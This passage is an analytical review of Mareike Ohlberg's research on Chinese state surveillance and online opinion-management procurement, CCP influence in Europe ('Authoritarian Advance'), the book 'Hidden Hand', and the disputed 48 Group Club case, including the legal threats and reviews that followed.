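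Batke and Ohlberg found that many of the national programmes and methods used in Xinjiang were also used elsewhere in China. They argued that the main difference was the target. Xinjiang's authorities watch entire ethnic and religious groups, while those in other regions concentrate on particular categories of people, such as migrants, petitioners and former prisoners. The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* notes that reporters had tended to treat Xinjiang as an outlier where the authorities try out technology before spreading it. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had also called it a testing ground.

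Their main example is Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang with 484 cameras. A 2017 feasibility study proposed 4,791 more advanced ones, including 70 for facial recognition, 50 of them in mosques. The comparison is plausible, but the dataset has only 176 notices from Xinjiang, from years when surveillance there was expanding fast. Officials had probably deleted others after the press reported on them, so the most sensitive purchases may be the most likely to be missing.

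According to ChinaFile, companies act as middlemen, posting the purchasing notices and producing the long attachments. Two counties in Gansu province used identical words to describe a system that would give everyone on camera a daily risk score. They may have followed the same instructions, copied each other or received the text from a shared contractor. The wording of an attachment is therefore weaker evidence of what local officials believed than the decision to spend money.

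Links between surveillance and particular arrests are the hardest to establish. In February 2020 police caught the civil rights lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had been in hiding for nearly two months without a mobile phone but sometimes went outside. Facial recognition may have led police to him. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that proof of such a link was like "a needle in the sea".

Batke and Ohlberg acknowledge nearly all these limits and present the notices mainly as evidence of intent. They go further in closing, claiming that China already has "perhaps the most agile, invasive, and omnipresent surveillance capabilities in the world". Chinese purchasing records alone cannot show how China ranks against countries whose records nobody examined in the same way. The claim may well be true, though, and the experts they interviewed point to the number of cameras and the lack of legal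 restraint.

### Buying help with public opinion

"Message Control" is about a market that had received less attention. Chinese offices pay companies to track what people write online, warn of trouble and help to "handle" it, which can mean deleting posts or publishing many others to obscure them. For example, a company called Warming High-Tech drafted a report for the central authorities within hours of the death of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumours" about Covid-19. The company advised them to praise Li's contribution while shutting down rumours and hostile information from abroad.

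Propaganda departments and police were the most frequent customers, but courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices also bought monitoring. In Beijing alone, about 40 party and state offices had each sought their own system. ChinaFile gives two main reasons. Central instructions from 2016 required offices at every level to monitor and answer public opinion, and local officials could protect their careers by keeping complaints from reaching Beijing. Some of these tools therefore help officials hide problems from their own superiors, as well as helping the party watch the public.

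The most extreme request came from the Beijing High People's Court in 2019. It wanted 10,000 accounts on the social network Weibo and 20,000 on other sites, along with software that could publish 5,000 posts an hour. The accounts were to look as if they belonged to people in 40 cities. The system would also score the court's human commenters. Recycled comments and those of three characters or fewer would earn no points, and a comment hinting that paid commenting existed would lose six points.

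Rachel Stern of Berkeley, who studies Chinese courts' purchases, called the scale unusual, so the court can't be treated as a typical buyer. A smaller request from police in Tieling, a minor north-eastern city, may be more representative. They wanted thousands of accounts for posting automated comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, all of which China blocks. Batke and Ohlberg found that notice on a provincial website. ChinaFile's *Methodology* says that the main dataset excludes such sites, so the market probably extended beyond the dataset's 3,108 notices.

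### Remarks on artificial intelligence

Where these notices mention AI, officials mostly hoped it would do their sorting and predicting. The Beijing court wanted a module that would forecast trends in public opinion from three years of data. In 2017, police in a district of Harbin, in the north-east, asked for software that would learn from old case files and pick out people who might become terrorists. "State of Surveillance" treats such requests with suspicion, citing experts who warn that predictive policing often discriminates and that companies probably exaggerate what their products can do.

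The German Marshall Fund lists a 2022 *New York Post* story, "China uses AI software to improve its surveillance capabilities", among Ohlberg's press appearances. The 2025 article in APuZ extends the concern from surveillance software to language models that repeat the party's narratives. In publications on digital control and propaganda, Ohlberg treats AI as an instrument of states and companies, and takes no position on AI alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) or on catastrophic risk.

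## Research based on collected cases: influence abroad

Ohlberg's most widely read publications collect cases in which the CCP tried to influence politics, media or universities outside China. She and several co-authors assembled the scattered evidence mostly from press reports, public statements and organisations' websites.

Researchers who collect such cases have to decide what counts, because all large countries court foreign politicians and promote their own view of the world, and much of this is open and legal. In December 2017 Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, objected to CCP activities that he called "covert, coercive, and corrupting", according to *The Meddling Kingdom*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*. Those three words are a workable test for distinguishing interference from ordinary influence. Ohlberg and the co-authors look at a wider range of activities,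 so some of their cases would not count as interference under this test.

### "Authoritarian Advance"

*Authoritarian Advance* (2018) argued that Europe was watching Russia closely and neglecting China, whose influence would matter more in the long run. Ohlberg wrote it with Thorsten Benner of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, and three colleagues at MERICS, Jan Gaspers, Lucrezia Poggetti and Kristin Shi-Kupfer. Stiftung Mercator paid for part of the research.

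In their account, Russia wants quick disruption, while China wants a European Union that is stable but pliant and divided. China needs Europe's market and technology, and sees Europe as a possible counterweight to the United States. Chinese officials therefore build relationships that may become useful only years later, for instance with politicians who will one day retire and look for paid work.

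The study divides this activity into three arenas:

| Arena | Main methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic elites | Investment, support for friendly officials, freezing relations with governments that offend | Former British prime minister David Cameron took a leading role in a $1 billion fund for Chinese-backed infrastructure |
| Media and public opinion | Paid supplements, cooperation agreements, access to the Chinese market | At least seven European newspapers carried *ChinaWatch* |
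| Civil society and academia | Think tanks, sponsored events and courses, student associations | A Chinese state academy opened a think tank in Budapest in April 2017 |

Many of these methods are open, though some are secret. Chinese officials had complained that Westerners were questioning normal business and cultural exchange. Benner and colleagues replied that "all areas of interaction with China are potentially problematic", because an authoritarian party stands behind the Chinese side. That is a fair reason to examine all exchanges, but it doesn't help a reader decide which are harmless.

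MERICS made the study's map of Chinese influence in Europe by searching English-language news from 2015 to 2017 for nine kinds of "influencing events". These included pressure on governments or individuals, but also meetings between heads of government, cultural events and academic events. A large circle on the map may therefore mean only that a country had a lot of contact with China and that the English-language press wrote about it.

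### Greece and Norway

In July 2016, Greece and Hungary fought to keep a direct reference to Beijing out of an EU statement about a court ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. In June 2017, Greece blocked an EU statement on China's human rights record at the UN Human Rights Council. It was the first time the EU had failed to agree on a statement there.

Both countries had received a lot of Chinese investment and financing. In May 2017, Greece's prime minister and president had also lavishly praised the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Greece had secured promises of several large deals, including an energy agreement supposedly worth $3 billion, most of which the authors expected never to materialise.

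The veto did affect European policy, but it is less clear what China did to get it. The timing is consistent with a deal trading investment for votes, but also with the Greek government offering its help unasked. The authors say that European leaders often did this, and call it "preemptive obedience". A veto offered unasked would hurt the EU just as much, but it would be hard to describe as Chinese interference.

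Norway is a clearer case of coercion, because China's punishment was public and the reason for it was obvious. China froze political relations after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and did not restore them until 2016. When people called for Liu's release in July 2017, Prime Minister Erna Solberg refused to comment because she did not want to endanger talks on a free trade agreement.

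The same tactic failed against the European Parliament. A committee's trip to China was postponed after the Parliament's president met the Dalai Lama in September 2016, but the Parliament kept criticising China's human rights record. Benner and colleagues conclude that EU institutions may be better able to stand up to Beijing than individual member states.

In October 2016 the Czech president, prime minister and both speakers of parliament publicly rebuked three ministers for meeting the Dalai Lama. China's ambassador had paid a confidential visit to the president's office beforehand. The authors acknowledged that they could not tell whether Beijing was shaping such decisions or whether governments were acting on their own to please it. They also had difficulty tracing any effect of *ChinaWatch* on the newspapers that carried it, and thought Chinese funding of European think tanks had so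 far had a limited effect on policy.

### What Europe should do

Germany's foreign minister had asked China to follow a "One Europe" policy and stop lobbying EU members separately. Benner and colleagues found this somewhat hypocritical, since Germany and France had their own privileged talks with Beijing. Smaller countries copied them by joining the 16+1, a group that China had set up with central and eastern European states. Benner and colleagues wanted the large members to be the first to use their own channels for common European interests.

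Their other recommendations include:

- public and philanthropic money for China research that does not depend on Chinese funding;
- EU investment attractive enough to compete with Chinese offers;
- powers to block state-driven takeovers, including takeovers of media companies;
- a ban on party funding from outside Europe;
- disclosure rules for universities, think tanks and media, covering money from all non-EU countries;
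- legal advice and a trusted contact for Chinese residents whom the party puts under pressure.

This programme is tougher than the one in Ohlberg's 2016 paper, which relied mainly on transparency and codes of conduct. The authors now also wanted much more counter-intelligence work. But they warned against copying China's methods, and against a "witch-hunt" of people of Chinese descent, which would support the party's claim to speak for all of them.

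Chinese state media interpreted the study in different ways. MERICS's *Li Keqiang at the EU-China Summit* describes one Chinese-language website treating the study as another Western story about a "China threat". *Reference News*, a digest that many officials read, summarised it under a headline suggesting that China's influence and acceptance in Europe were growing, which shows that a warning about the party's influence can also help promote it.

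According to the study, Chinese influence was likely to grow fastest in Europe's smaller and poorer countries, especially in the east and south. This prediction has not held in at least part of the region. *Borrowed mouths and laundered messages*, a later policy analysis from PubAffairs Bruxelles, calls central and eastern Europe "something of a defensive vanguard" against Chinese manipulation, and no longer a "Trojan horse".

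### The argument of *Hidden Hand*

"Authoritarian Advance" mentions Clive Hamilton as a victim of self-censorship. In November 2017 an Australian publisher dropped Hamilton's *Silent Invasion*, a book about Chinese influence in Australia, because it feared action by Beijing. Hamilton found another publisher, then wrote a sequel with Ohlberg about North America and western Europe. According to the sequel's author note, Ohlberg worked at MERICS from 2016 to 2020, so the research for the book probably overlapped with that job.

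*Hidden Hand* came out in German in May 2020 and in English from June. The Australian edition is subtitled *Exposing How the Chinese Communist Party Is Reshaping the World*, while Optimum Publishing International announced the Canadian edition with the subtitle *How the Communist Party of China is reshaping the World* in *Optimum acquires rights to Hidden Hand by Clive Hamilton and Mareike Ohlberg*.

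In *Hidden Hand*, Hamilton and Ohlberg argue that the CCP wants to remake the international order "without a shot being fired". They say it works inside other countries to win supporters, silence critics and subvert institutions. It mainly targets Western elites, and wants them either to welcome China's dominance or to think that resistance is pointless. In their view, Western analysts still debate whether China is an opponent, but the party settled the question about thirty years ago, when the Soviet Union collapsed and the party saw enemies all around. The book continues the argument of Ohlberg's 2016 paper but focuses much more on what the party does abroad.

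After two introductory chapters, the book covers the party's targets and methods in turn: national politicians, mayors and sister cities, business, the Chinese diaspora, espionage, media, culture, think tanks, universities and the United Nations. The Australian edition has about 270 pages of text and more than 110 pages of notes. Readers can use the notes to check individual claims, but a conclusion drawn from many well-sourced incidents can still be too strong.

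Hamilton and Ohlberg accept that other countries do some of the same things as the CCP, but say the party differs in "the scope, degree of organisation, and eagerness to use coercion". Coercion is the easiest of these to show. In October 2019, the Eastman School of Music in New York State learned that its orchestra could tour China only without its three South Korean members, because Beijing was still punishing South Korea for installing an American anti-missile system. The dean agreed to leave them behind, but the school cancelled the tour after students and others protested.

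The evidence for the party's largest ambitions is thinner. Ohlberg and her co-author call the Belt and Road Initiative Beijing's main mechanism for reordering world politics. They quote a 2015 speech by Qiao Liang, a retired general, who described the initiative as a way for China to gain dominance over the United States. They admit that Qiao is "a pusher of boundaries", and a retired officer's speech is a much weaker guide to policy than the directives Ohlberg used in earlier work. They also cite leaked minutes of a Chinese-Malaysian meeting about a project that was political but had to look market-driven to the public. The minutes are better evidence, but they concern only one project.

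Like "Authoritarian Advance", the book distinguishes the party from the Chinese people and describes many Chinese abroad as the party's first victims. It is less generous to Western opponents, arguing that people who call critics of the CCP racist have fallen for a ruse and are, "at worst", agents of influence. Some may be, but the book gives little credit to readers who worry about prejudice for ordinary reasons.

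### The 48 Group Club

The book's most disputed case is the 48 Group Club, a London body that promotes trade and good relations with China. It goes back to 48 British businessmen who travelled to China in the early 1950s, when very few Westerners did. Its chairman in 2020 was Stephen Perry, whose father had been one of the 48.

Hamilton and Ohlberg relied heavily on what the club published about itself. The Times' *British elite ‘being groomed by China’* (2020) traced their account of a 2018 meeting between Perry and Xi Jinping to Perry's own blog, which they cite six more times when discussing the club. Xi praised the club's work at the meeting. That year Perry was the only Briton among ten foreigners to receive a Chinese medal for friendship and reform. The club's website listed current and former MPs, peers, chief executives and academics as "fellows".

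From this the authors concluded that Beijing valued the club very highly and used it to groom the British elite. They called it Beijing's most powerful instrument of influence and intelligence gathering in Britain, with a "decisive role" in British attitudes to China. They also judged that Britain had "passed the point of no return" and would probably fail if it tried to leave Beijing's orbit.

The first step is well supported, because Xi does not give medals to people the party distrusts and Perry had no reason to invent his access. The later steps need evidence of what the fellows did because of the club, which a list of names can't show. When The Times rang some of them, the former home secretary Jack Straw had never heard of the club, and the Conservative MP Richard Graham did not know he was a fellow. Lord Heseltine, a former deputy prime minister, confirmed his links and said he had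 spoken frankly about China at the club's dinners. The club said that a fellowship was an honour and carried no obligations.

The club also complained that the authors had never contacted it. A few telephone calls would have shown that the list was weak evidence, although documents are often more reliable than interviews with people who have something to hide.

### The legal threat

In June 2020, lawyers for Perry and the club objected to several sentences in the book as incorrect or defamatory. The club denied being "in any sense a vehicle for Beijing". The British publisher, Oneworld, reported receiving lawyers' letters, though The Week's *48 Group Club* described this as legal action to stop publication.

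The letters delayed the Canadian edition, which had been due on 21 May. Optimum Publishing International said in *Hidden Hand, On Hold pending legal inquiry* that it would wait for clearance from its lawyers, and it released the book soon afterwards. Oneworld took legal advice, rejected the claims and moved the British and American publication date forward from September to 6 August, according to The Bookseller's *UK business club pursue legal action against Oneworld*. By then the German edition had sold about 18,000 copies. Hamilton told the club that the book was "meticulously documented" and that the authors stood by their research.

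The dispute probably helped sales. *Revealing China’s “Hidden Hand”* (2020), a review in the *Journal of Democracy*, attributes reprints of the book to the press coverage and suggests that China's propaganda department should learn from the episode that objecting to something can publicise it.

### Reviews

In a review for *The Sunday Times*, Michael Sheridan (2020) called *Hidden Hand* "revelatory". He was struck by an event at which China's ambassador in London invited British admirers of Xi to study Xi's thoughts on diplomacy. About 70 people came, including lords, professors and journalists. Sheridan understandably found this depressing. But presenting the official line to guests is part of an ambassador's job, and on Turnbull's test the event was not interference unless something hidden lay behind it.

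*Ben Bland reviews Hidden Hand* began with a firmer case, in which the effect is known. In 2017 a large academic publisher quietly removed thousands of articles from its websites in China because they covered subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests. "Authoritarian Advance" had already reported that the academic publishers Springer Nature and Cambridge University Press admitted censoring articles in China, and that only Cambridge reversed its decision.

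Andrew Podger made the most direct criticism in The Conversation's *Book review*, which called *Hidden Hand* extremely detailed but neither balanced nor scholarly. In an earlier review of *Silent Invasion*, Podger had accepted that Hamilton raised genuine issues, but thought it "precisely the wrong direction" to start from the premise that China was an enemy bent on world domination. Podger reached a similar verdict on *Hidden Hand*, while conceding that Xi's tighter controls had made it more important not to be naive. The disagreement is mostly about what to conclude from the cases. A trade dinner or a sister-city agreement is part of a plan for dominance if the party has a single such plan, but otherwise many of these contacts look like ordinary diplomacy and business.

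McDonald (2020), in *In plain sight*, questioned whether Beijing was really winning, and summed up the book's picture of Britain as "irretrievably in the Chinese orbit". Events soon contradicted that picture. The British government had allowed Huawei a part in its 5G network early in 2020, but reversed the decision in July, before the British edition was published. Datt and Dunning, in *United Kingdom*, a country report for the US organisation Freedom House, found strong resistance to Chinese influence between 2019 and 2021. Several media outlets stopped carrying paid Chinese inserts, the regulator withdrew the licence of China's state television channel CGTN, and public opinion of the Chinese government worsened.

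### Work since *Hidden Hand*

Hamilton and Ohlberg had left developing countries out of the book but said that the party's influence there urgently needed study. Ohlberg covered part of this subject in a 2022 paper on united front work in sub-Saharan Africa for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research institute. On 23 March 2023, Ohlberg testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on influence and interference. "Image Control", written with Katja Drinhausen, Ivana Karásková and Grzegorz Stec, was published in September 2023. It again covers Europe, with cases from Sweden, Lithuania and the Czech Republic, and also discusses generative AI.

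Ohlberg discussed the 48 Group Club again in an interview for *What Is the 48 Group Club*, an autumn 2025 article in the online magazine Domino Theory. Ohlberg described the club as close to Britain's political fringe in its affinity for Marxism and Chinese ideology. Its members, Ohlberg said, were "not powerful, per se", and not particularly rich or influential, but they ran "an effective format that a lot of people use". This is much more modest than the book's claim that the club was Beijing's most powerful instrument in Britain, and it fits the evidence better. The club gives politicians and companies access to Chinese leaders, which Beijing could withdraw at any time.

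Other specialists disagree about how much this matters. Steve Tsang, who directs the China institute at SOAS in London, told the magazine that the club "doesn't really do much". Andrew Yeh of the China Strategic Risks Institute called it a fairly blatant example of elite capture, in which China cultivates influential people who may then promote its interests. But he said it was unclear what being a fellow involved, and that the British politicians on the list were mostly from the 2000s and 2010s. After the book came out, Tony Blair denied being a fellow. Peter Mandelson, later Britain's ambassador in Washington, said he had not known he was a member, although he had attended at least one meeting and travelled to Beijing with Perry for the medal ceremony. The magazine found no evidence that the club had done anything illegal.

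The club was in the news again in 2026, when critics accused Keir Starmer's government of putting trade with China ahead of security, citing its approval of a large new Chinese embassy in London and the dropping of charges against two men accused of spying for China. Domino Theory's *American and British Leaders Call Out 48 Group Club for Troubling Ties* concedes that the club's influence on these decisions "may not be decisive", but adds that united front work rarely is. That may well be true, but it makes the claim of influence very hard to disprove.
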